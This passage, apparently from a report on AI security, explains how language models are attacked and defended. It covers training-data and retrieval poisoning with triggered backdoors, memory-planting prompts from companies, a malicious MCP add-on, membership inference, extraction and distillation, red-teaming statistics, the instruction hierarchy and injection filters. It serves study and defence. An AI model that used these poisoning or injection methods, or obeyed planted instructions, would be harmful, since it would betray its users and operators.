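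The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

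Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first round of training. Most harmful behaviours, such as obeying a forbidden request, become measurable only after a developer has trained the model further to act as an assistant. That second round of training might also remove the backdoor, which the study did not test. When the researchers taught an existing open model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also did not test complex behaviours, such as an agent leaking files only in a particular setting, which may need more examples. Their largest model was much smaller than today's leading models.

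In a separate experiment, the team tested a somewhat more harmful behaviour. They planted examples in the second round of training for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would have to get the poisoned examples into a data set that the developer assembles itself, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor, which is harder than publishing a web page.

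The study therefore makes a good case for counting poisoned documents rather than calculating their percentage, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant leak email.

One defence is a provenance check. The developer records where each document came from and stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the document. This detects changes made after the developer reviewed the data, but a document that contained an attack from the start will pass. The developer could accept only vetted sources, though this would exclude most of the web.

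Developers can also filter the text itself. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, which was too few. But an attacker who expected that filter could plant 625 and still get 250 through. Random tokens are also unusually easy to spot. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a response that never appears in the training text, so a search for the bad response would find nothing.

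### Planted documents must be retrieved and believed

A planted file in Ruth's document store has no effect until the assistant reads it. When Ruth asks a question, the search software typically converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then adds the few closest passages to the context window. The planted passage has to be among them, and the model then has to accept it over whatever else it has read:

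chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance that the model believes it once retrieved

Suppose someone shares a false summary of Ruth's lease with her. If the system's search returns the summary for 60% of her questions about rent, and the model relies on it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for 30% of the questions. Making a passage easier to find can also make it less convincing, because text stuffed with likely search terms may read like spam.

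Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, dealt with this by writing passages in two parts, one to match the expected question and one to support the false answer. They planted five passages for each target question in collections of millions of texts, and the models gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. As with training data, the share of poisoned text hardly mattered, because the planted passages only had to outrank the genuine ones for one question. But the researchers chose the questions in advance, and an attacker who can't guess what Ruth will ask or how she will word it should do worse.

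An operator can make the search return more passages, so that genuine ones outnumber the planted ones, but each request then takes longer and costs more. The operator could instead restrict the search to files that Ruth wrote or approved. This would remove the easiest way for strangers to plant text, but the assistant would no longer find the landlord's real letter.

### Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memories

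An item planted in an agent's memory can affect unrelated conversations. Chu describes an attack called MINJA that plants false entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with no direct access to the memory. It stored these entries 98.2% of the time. That figure measures only storage, and for the attack to work, the agent must also retrieve an entry later and act on it.

Businesses have already tried a simpler version on the public. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional entries in the assistants' memories. They came from 31 real companies in finance, health, law and other fields, including one that sold security products.

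Some websites hid prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Suppose Ruth clicks such a button on a letting agency's blog. The button opens her assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the agency as a trusted source. Weeks later, she asks which agency to use and gets a recommendation biased towards that one. Because the request appeared in the box where Ruth normally types, the assistant had good reason to treat it as hers. Training a model to give users' instructions priority over those in web pages doesn't help here, because the request arrives as user input.

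Microsoft traced the practice to free tools marketed as a way to get cited in AI answers, which website owners can install as a plugin. It also warned that an assistant that trusts a whole website may trust the comments strangers leave there.

The evidence that companies are trying this is solid, but the effect on users is unknown. Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how often a later recommendation changed. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

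Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but a company planting instructions this way could evade the search by rewording its prompt. Users can inspect and delete saved memories, but deleting all of them also removes the preferences that made memory useful. An assistant could record which page or click led to each memory, which would make suspicious ones easier to trace, though someone would still have to review the records.

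### An add-on that copied outgoing mail

Many agents get their tools from add-ons written by other people. The code in a malicious add-on carries out the harmful action itself, so its publisher doesn't have to fool the model.

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security described a malicious add-on, postmark-mcp, in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The add-on let AI assistants send email through a commercial service called Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised. The next version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an address the publisher controlled. Postmark said it had no connection with the add-on.

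If Ruth's assistant had used this add-on, it would have replied to her landlord as she asked, but the add-on's publisher would also have received the letter. The model's output would have looked normal, so neither a filter on that output nor a better-trained model would have caught the theft. Koi guessed from roughly 1,500 downloads a week that about 300 organisations were using the add-on.

A malicious add-on can also attack through the model. The software puts each tool's description in the context window so that the model can use the tool, and Chu notes that a publisher can hide instructions in the description.

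An operator can approve one version of an add-on and refuse updates until someone has reviewed the changes. In this case, a careful reviewer would have had a good chance of seeing the added line. Reviewing takes time and delays security fixes, which arrive through the same updates.

### Membership inference as a likelihood ratio

In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can reveal something private even if the model never repeats the record. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, for example, showing that a person's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

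The attack works because models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on. A low loss alone proves little, since some text is easy to predict anyway. The attacker therefore trains a set of similar models, some with the record and some without it, and compares the target model's loss with both groups:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observed loss if the record was in the training data ÷ probability of the observed loss if it was not

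(For a continuous quantity such as loss, these are probability densities.)

Suppose the operator of the mail assistant trained its model on customers' letters, and someone who has a copy of one of Ruth's letters wants to know whether it was included. In the attacker's own models, the loss on that letter averages 2.0 when the letter was in the training data and 3.0 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The operator's model has a loss of 2.2. If both groups follow a normal distribution,

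likelihood ratio = exp(−0.2² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)) ÷ exp(−0.8² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)) = 0.923 ÷ 0.278 ≈ 3.3

The observed loss is 3.3 times as likely if the operator trained on the letter as if it did not. An attacker who first put the chance that the letter was in the training data at 50% should now put it at about 77%. If only one letter in 100 was in the training data, the chance rises from 1% to about 3%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), who developed this form of the test in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argued that researchers should report how many training examples an attack identifies while making very few false accusations. An attack with good average accuracy may still be unable to identify any training example with confidence.

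Membership inference works poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that several simpler attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this partly to training on enormous data sets with few passes over each document. Models trained further on a small private collection are more exposed, because that training may repeat each record many times.

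Differential privacy limits what any such test can reveal. The training program caps how far each record can move the weights and adds random noise to every update. For any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible, the likelihood ratio can never exceed e^ε. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7, so the attacker in the example could not have reached 3.3, and a 50% suspicion could rise to 73% at most.

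The noise makes the model less capable. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it trained entirely with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2, and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records. For ten copies of the same record, the limit rises to e^(10ε), so differential privacy does little to protect text that appears many times and practically nothing to stop 250 poisoned documents.

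### Recovering memorised training text

Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. An attacker can find these passages by generating a large amount of text with the model and keeping what it predicts with unusually high confidence. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They checked 1,800 candidates against the training data and confirmed that 604 were memorised, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

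Training a model as an assistant makes memorised text harder to elicit but doesn't remove it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries. The attack used an unusual kind of prompt that made the model stop behaving like an assistant.

Repetition greatly increases the risk that a model will reproduce its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, is an effective defence, and other research has found that it can also improve the model. Its main drawback is the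 computing needed to find near-copies among billions of documents. Deduplication also can't protect a secret that the model memorises even though it appears only once.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone with enough answers can also copy the model. For a very simple model the copy can be exact. Suppose a company charges for access to a model that computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A customer can recover every number in the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b with three queries. The input (0, 0) returns b, (1, 0) returns b + w₁, and (0, 1) returns b + w₂. Subtracting b from the last two outputs gives w₁ and w₂.

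Nobody can solve for a large language model's billions of weights in this way, but a competitor can imitate its behaviour through distillation. The competitor collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a rival's model without permission is controversial.

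In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each.

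| Laboratory | Alleged in February 2026 | Alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
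| SenseTime | None | No count given; bought transcripts from resellers |

The periods differ, so the table can't show which laboratory was most active overall. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic had also accused Alibaba in June, counting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Those requests included working passwords and internal company documents. A customer who chose one of these companies for its privacy terms would have had no way of knowing that Anthropic was receiving the data.

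In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory with similar accusations. It named six companies and said the practice had begun by late 2024 (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Internazionale, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

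Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the laboratories and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China. Its accounts also differ on whether Alibaba targeted the restricted model Mythos Preview. According to Kundu, the June letter said Alibaba was after the model's abilities, whereas the September report says Anthropic has seen no attempts against it.

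The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that Chinese developers widely use answers from American models as training data. The review, which appears in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, supports the claim that distillation is common, but not the specific claims about fraudulent accounts. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, so the dispute is mainly about how the laboratories obtained access and whose data they used.

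The Reuters review says that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios conceded this in an April memo that accused China of industrial-scale theft, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic's main safety concern is that distillation copies the skills without the safeguards. An attacker could also use a distilled model as the substitute needed to prepare altered images or prompts for the original.

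Anthropic's figures suggest that rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make, would achieve little against these campaigns. Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account, which an honest company running a coding agent could also reach. Xiaomi's alleged campaign averaged about 13 requests per account per day, and a limit low enough to stop that would make the product useless to ordinary customers.

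Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts, and bans whole networks at once. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved to another. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts, which burdens some honest customers. It now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. The summary is less useful for training a rival model, but it also makes it harder for legitimate developers to see why Claude made a mistake.

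None of these measures addresses transcripts that resellers collect from real users. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The questions in these transcripts come from people who want the answers, so the traffic contains few of the repetitive prompts that reveal a distillation campaign.

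## How offensive tests are run and what their numbers mean

Offensive testing, or red teaming, means authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Most published success rates for jailbreaks and injections come from such tests, so readers need to know how the testers worked before relying on the numbers. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) distinguishes three levels of effort. A vulnerability assessment looks for known problems, such as an outdated software library, without attacking anything. A penetration test attacks chosen components to show what an intruder could do with those problems. In a full red-team engagement, testers pursue a goal such as stealing data by any route within agreed legal and ethical limits, often without warning the staff who defend the system.

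### Permission, scope and the version under test

Suppose the operator of Ruth's mail assistant hires testers before a release. Attacking a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in many countries, so the operator and testers first agree in writing on what the testers may attack. Harguess and Ward say such tests are usually run on a separate copy of the system, where a successful attack can't damage the live product or expose customers' data. The testers would fill that copy's inboxes with invented mail. They also need a list of the product's parts, including the model version, data sources and software libraries, because an attack could come through any of them.

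The operator then decides which version of the system to give the testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs. Testing an early model without safeguards shows its basic risks, but the results may be out of date once the developer adds protections. Testing a released product gives the most realistic results because all its filters and account enforcement are in place, but the public is already using it.

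A test of the model alone can overstate or understate the danger of the product. The 2026 injection competition ran without the developers' outer filters, so some of its successful attacks might have failed against a finished product. But the software around a model also has flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing product at Microsoft with an outdated component, through which a malicious video file could have reached internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. The developers updated the component and cut off its network access. The mail assistant's operator therefore can't assume that the attack success rate reported by the model's developer applies to its own product.

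### From harmful outcomes back to attacks

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team describes each finding by the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness that made them work, and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the impact and work backwards. For the mail assistant, testers might list a contract that reaches a stranger, a deleted message and a summary that omits a rent increase, then ask who could cause each outcome and how. Testers who start from a catalogue of known attacks may instead spend a week getting the assistant to swear at its user, which is embarrassing but does Ruth no harm.

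The model's abilities and its setting narrow the list further. Testers don't need to test disguised instructions on a small model that can't decode them. A model also poses much more risk summarising patient records than helping with short stories.

### Simple attacks against whole systems

Microsoft's testers found that basic techniques often work as well as attacks that compute gradients, and sometimes better. One model that accepted images usually refused forbidden requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request on a picture. In another operation, the testers wrote all the prompts by hand. They extracted the names of a product's internal functions, used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to obtain private user data.

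Bullwinkel and colleagues support this lesson with case studies and with Apruzzese and colleagues' work on phishing, but they don't measure simple attacks against gradient attacks. Still, their experience comes from commercial products with many components, which academic tests of isolated models rarely cover. On that basis, the mail assistant's testers could sensibly try handwritten emails before optimised images.

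Testing by hand soon becomes too slow, so Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates variations of a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, repeated automated trials also give an estimate of how often an attack works. People still choose which outcomes matter and devise attacks that pass through several components. OpenAI combines manual and automated testing by having people write the first prompts and a model produce many more like them.

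### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas an adaptive test revises its attacks to suit the target. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the difference in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. "Hijacking" here means an indirect injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task. CAISI attacked agents based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich that gives agents simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools.

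The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. Since it worked on held-back tasks, it wasn't fitted to particular examples, and the new attacks also worked with the travel, chat and banking tools. The model is now old, so the 81% rate is weak evidence about current agents. But a company that had run only the older attacks would have reported that its product was fairly secure.

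Automated attackers can now adapt without a human team. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that keeps a written library of strategies and revises its attacks based on their results. In 21 of the competition's scenarios, it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 28.6% of the time on the first try and 42.9% within ten tries. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in one scenario (4.8%) within ten tries.

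Only 1.0% of human attempts on Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded, but that comparison overstates the program's advantage. The human figure includes every exploratory attempt by people of all skill levels, while the program started with strategies it had learned from other scenarios, partly by attacking Sonnet 4.5. There were also only 21 scenarios, so each one shifts the program's result by almost five percentage points.

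Static tests use the same attacks on every system, so they remain useful for comparing models or checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. They become less informative once developers have trained against those attacks. CAISI values public competitions because participants keep looking for new attacks.

### Judging what counts as a success

For many attacks on agents, a program can check the log to see whether the attack worked. For example, it can look for the tool call in which the mail assistant sent the lease to the attacker's address. Written answers are harder to score because someone has to decide whether a reply would really help with a crime or whether a summary hides an attack. Testers often give this job to another language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that such judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are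 less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the researchers call in experts.

Judging errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks on the mail assistant and five succeed. The judge catches four of the five but also wrongly flags 1% of the 995 failures, or about ten. The testers then report 14 successes, most of them false, and a success rate of 1.4% when the true rate is 0.5%. People can correct this by reading every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed because any real successes the judge missed are among the unflagged cases.

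The criterion for success can change the result even when the judge applies it correctly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harmfulness to identical model outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two open-weight models, two attacks and one set of English prompts, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often. The study also reviewed 76 papers and found that researchers often took their criteria from earlier datasets or judges without saying what they were.

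The success rates in the injection competition also depended on a scoring cutoff. A language model scored each agent's answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether it concealed the attack, and the answer passed if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose the cutoff from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. A lower cutoff would have raised the success rates but wouldn't have changed the check on the harmful action itself.

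Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then choose whether to submit it for judging. The published success rates are based on all attempts, so an attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure even if it worked. The overall rate was 3.2%, but it would have been 12.8% as a share of the 67,634 submissions.

### What an average hides

The competition's best result was for Claude Opus 4.5, which fell to 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. These attempts covered 37 tasks, or about 324 per task if participants had spread them evenly. If every attempt had also had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, then

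expected share of tasks that fall = 1 − (1 − 0.005)³²⁴ ≈ 80%

If the roughly 60 successes had been spread at random across the 37 tasks, about 30 tasks would have had at least one. Only 13 did (35%), so the successes were much more concentrated than the average suggests.

Some tasks were probably easier than others. If each of the 13 tasks with successful attacks had received 324 attempts, their average success rate would have been about 1.4%, nearly three times the published figure. People also chose which tasks to attack, and could repeat a working attack with small changes. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one altered word still counted as a new success. An operator can't tell from the 0.5% figure whether its own product resembles one of the 13 tasks or one of the other 24.

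Averages across different kinds of agent can mislead in the same way. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% of the time overall, but 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots. An operator that used it only for coding would face a different risk from one that let it browse.

CAISI's experiments show a similar spread. The team tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25.

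Some attacks must have had very little chance of success on any try, because the average success rate after 25 tries was only 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance per try, nearly all would have succeeded at least once. Even an attack with a 5% chance per try would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25. Repetition therefore helps an attacker most when single attempts sometimes work, and hardly at all when they almost always fail.

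The five tasks also differ greatly in the harm they do, which a success rate doesn't measure. The file theft succeeded less often than average, but one success would be far worse than a harmless email to a stranger. Running a malicious program was likely to succeed and could give the attacker control of the user's computer. CAISI therefore recommends reading results task by task. The mail assistant's operator could reasonably accept a 5% chance of a mislabelled message but refuse to launch with a 1% chance of a stolen contract.

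### No successes in 300 trials

Testers sometimes report that no attack succeeded. If they ran n independent trials, a simple approximation called the rule of three gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result:

upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 300 attack trials succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 1%, because a system with a true rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of withstanding all 300. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

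A 1% success rate can still matter. If a stranger sent Ruth 100 hostile emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The true success rate may also be above zero on the 24 tasks where nobody beat Opus 4.5. If 324 independent attempts on one task all failed, the upper limit on the success rate for that task would still be 0.9%, which is higher than the model's average across all tasks.

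The rule also requires trials that are independent and typical of what real attackers will try. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may amount to little more than a single trial, because whatever defeats one probably defeats the rest. Dziemian and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale, since about 50 people produced most of the attempts. Their 95% interval for tool-using agents is narrow, from 4.68% to 4.96%, and appears to treat every attempt as independent. Trials of old attacks also can't limit how often a new attack will succeed. CAISI's rate rose from 11% to 81% because the attacks changed, and more trials of the original ones would only have measured the 11% more precisely.

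### Repair and retest

After the test, testers give the operator a report. Harguess and Ward recommend describing each finding by what an attacker could achieve with it. "An email from any sender can make the assistant forward a signed lease" is more informative to the operator than "the model is vulnerable to injection". The report should also include the input, the version tested and how often the attack worked, so that someone else can repeat the attack. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams design the fixes.

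The testers then repeat the original attack on the repaired system, try new versions of it, and run ordinary requests to see whether the repair has made the product less useful. Attacks used to train the repair can't serve as evidence that it works, because the system may have learned to resist little else.

Findings can also become reusable tests. Testers who attacked DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, found gaps in its handling of misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI gave their prompts to GPT-4 as examples for generating a larger set, then used a classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote the forbidden requests. Such a test is easy to repeat at every update, but its prompts are fixed, so it becomes outdated as new attacks appear.

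Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect such rounds to end, because no test can guarantee security and a repair may introduce new risks. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

### Whether red teaming gives assurance

Ahmad and colleagues, all from OpenAI, argue that outside testers find risks the developer missed and that independent experts make its risk assessments more trustworthy. The first claim has good support. Testers found that GPT-4o, a model that converses by voice, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI then built protections and tests for this fault. The second claim is more controversial. A 2024 paper they cite is titled *Red-teaming for generative AI: Silver bullet or security theater?* "Security theater" means measures that make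 the public feel safer without making it much safer.

There is a strong case for being suspicious of what companies say about these tests. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search may only mean that the testers had too little time, skill or access. The company usually chooses the testers, sets the scope and decides what to publish. It can announce that dozens of experts attacked its model without saying what they found, or what result would have stopped the launch. Some testers also have an interest in early access to new models, which can help their research or business.

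Ahmad and colleagues concede much of this. They say red teaming is not enough by itself, its results may no longer apply after an update, and it needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers accountable for what testers find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say safety can't be guaranteed. Better attack methods can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is mostly about who sets the thresholds and who sees the results.

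A test can still support a narrow claim. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak timings, for example, show how much effort its own experts needed. For the mail assistant, a useful statement would be that four named testers with full knowledge of the tools spent 200 hours trying to extract a contract by email and succeeded twice. The phrase "independently red-teamed" alone gives a buyer almost no information.

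### Bug bounties and legal protection

People keep using and attacking a system after a hired team's contract ends. A bug bounty keeps outsiders looking for flaws by offering to pay anyone who reports one under published rules. Bounties already extend beyond conventional security, and in 2021 Twitter ran one for bias in its algorithms. A bounty reaches people the operator would not have thought to hire, but they choose what to look for, so an easy or well-paid flaw may attract many reports and a difficult one none. The operator also has to say in advance what it will pay for. "The assistant sent a document to an address the user never approved" is easy to check, but "the assistant gave harmful advice" often leads to disputes.

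Outsiders need legal protection because they have no contract that authorises their attacks. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing or bind other countries. A tester may also lose an account for breaking the product's terms of use, which would end the research.

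A developer can remove much of this risk with a safe harbour, a written promise not to sue or suspend people who test within stated rules. However, an attacker can claim to be a researcher. The developer can reduce that problem by requiring testers to register, use their own accounts and report findings privately, though registration may discourage people who distrust the company.

### Why AI flaws fit vulnerability reporting badly

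In ordinary vulnerability reporting, the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor reproduces and fixes the flaw, and a public catalogue lists the affected product and the severity. This process worked well for EchoLeak, because Microsoft could close particular routes by which data left Copilot, but it is poorly suited to jailbreaks and general weaknesses to injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that conventional flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tester may not know how often the prompt works, why it works, which other prompts would also work, or whether everyone would agree that the answer is harmful.

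The first obstacle is reproducing the attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked at least half the time, but far from always. A vendor who tries a reported attack only once may therefore see it fail and wrongly dismiss the report. To prevent this, the finder should report the success rate over repeated runs, with the model version and settings.

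It may also be unclear who should receive the report. One attack template in the competition worked on nine models, so a report to a single developer would have left other developers' models exposed. The mail assistant's operator can limit what the assistant's tools do but can't retrain a model it rents, while the model's developer may never have seen the operator's product. Often neither has a faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may stop one wording of the attack but not others, so a catalogue entry marked "fixed" could mislead readers.

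Jailbreaks are also harder to publish than software flaws. A software vendor can publish a flaw's details once most customers have installed the fix, but publishing a jailbreak that has no complete fix shows other people how to use it. The competition's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all against the open-weight model Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model. This kept the most dangerous attacks from becoming public, but other researchers can't inspect the attacks behind the results for the strongest models, though they can ask the organisers to run the full set on a model for them.

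## Training models and filters to resist injected instructions

A developer can respond to a successful injection by retraining the model to ignore injected instructions, or by screening outside content before the model reads it. Researchers have tested both approaches heavily since 2025, and many defences that looked strong failed once attackers could adapt to them.

### Ranks for operators, users and tools

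Retraining needs a rule about whose text the model should obey. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2024, the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current version. The model's developer ranks first, then the operator, then the user, and last the text that tools return. The model starts with every response it could give and works down the ranks:

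allowed responses = responses allowed so far ∩ responses that fit this rank's instructions

If no response can satisfy both instructions, the model follows the higher-ranking one and ignores the other. Suppose the mail assistant's operator forbids bulk mailings. The model should comply if Ruth asks for a summary in French, which the rule allows, but decline if she asks it to send a message to 500 people.

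This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but an injection often adds a task without contradicting anything. Read literally, the rule would allow the model to summarise Ruth's mail and also forward her lease. The model has to infer that Ruth's request didn't give it permission to send documents, or learn that text from tools carries no authority.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking of instructions using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. A second model tries out drafts on the model being trained, then fills the slot with a message that conflicts with the high-ranking instruction. A short program checks whether the reply obeyed the high-ranking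 instruction. A model could score well on these tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password, so the team added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training slightly reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversation, from 71% to 66%. Programs can grade only simple rules, but the gains extended to tests from other sources, ranging from 0 to 15 percentage points. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) points out that research on the hierarchy has covered instructions in text but not in images.

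Training a model on the instruction hierarchy doesn't make it safe from a persistent attacker. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained this way. Their automated attacker, allowed up to 248 attempts per task, succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks had worked against another model, so the result doesn't estimate the usual success rate.

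### Filters that scan incoming content

An injection filter is usually a small classifier that reads each email, web page or tool result before the main model does. Its developer trains it on ordinary text and known injections. If a document's score passes a threshold, the software withholds the document. An operator can add such a filter to a rented model without retraining anything. Injections are harder to detect than the dangerous subjects that Constitutional Classifiers look for, because an injection can request something ordinary, such as forwarding a lease, and its wording may be innocent.

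A filter that discards a whole document also discards what the user needed from it. He et al. measured this loss by running five fixed attacks on an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time and the agent finished 44.5% of its users' tasks. The PromptGuard filter cut attack success to 10.3% and task completion to 25.5%, while the PIGuard filter cut attack success to 3.3% and task completion to 33.8%.

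Neither filter reduced the number of tasks that agent finished when there was no attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, PromptGuard lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks from 40.2% to 32.0%. An attacker could also exploit the loss under attack to stop an assistant from completing a task. Someone who can comment on Ruth's shared contract could add a suspicious sentence, and the filter would hide the contract from her assistant. Nothing would leak, but the assistant could no longer compare the rent figures.

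### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

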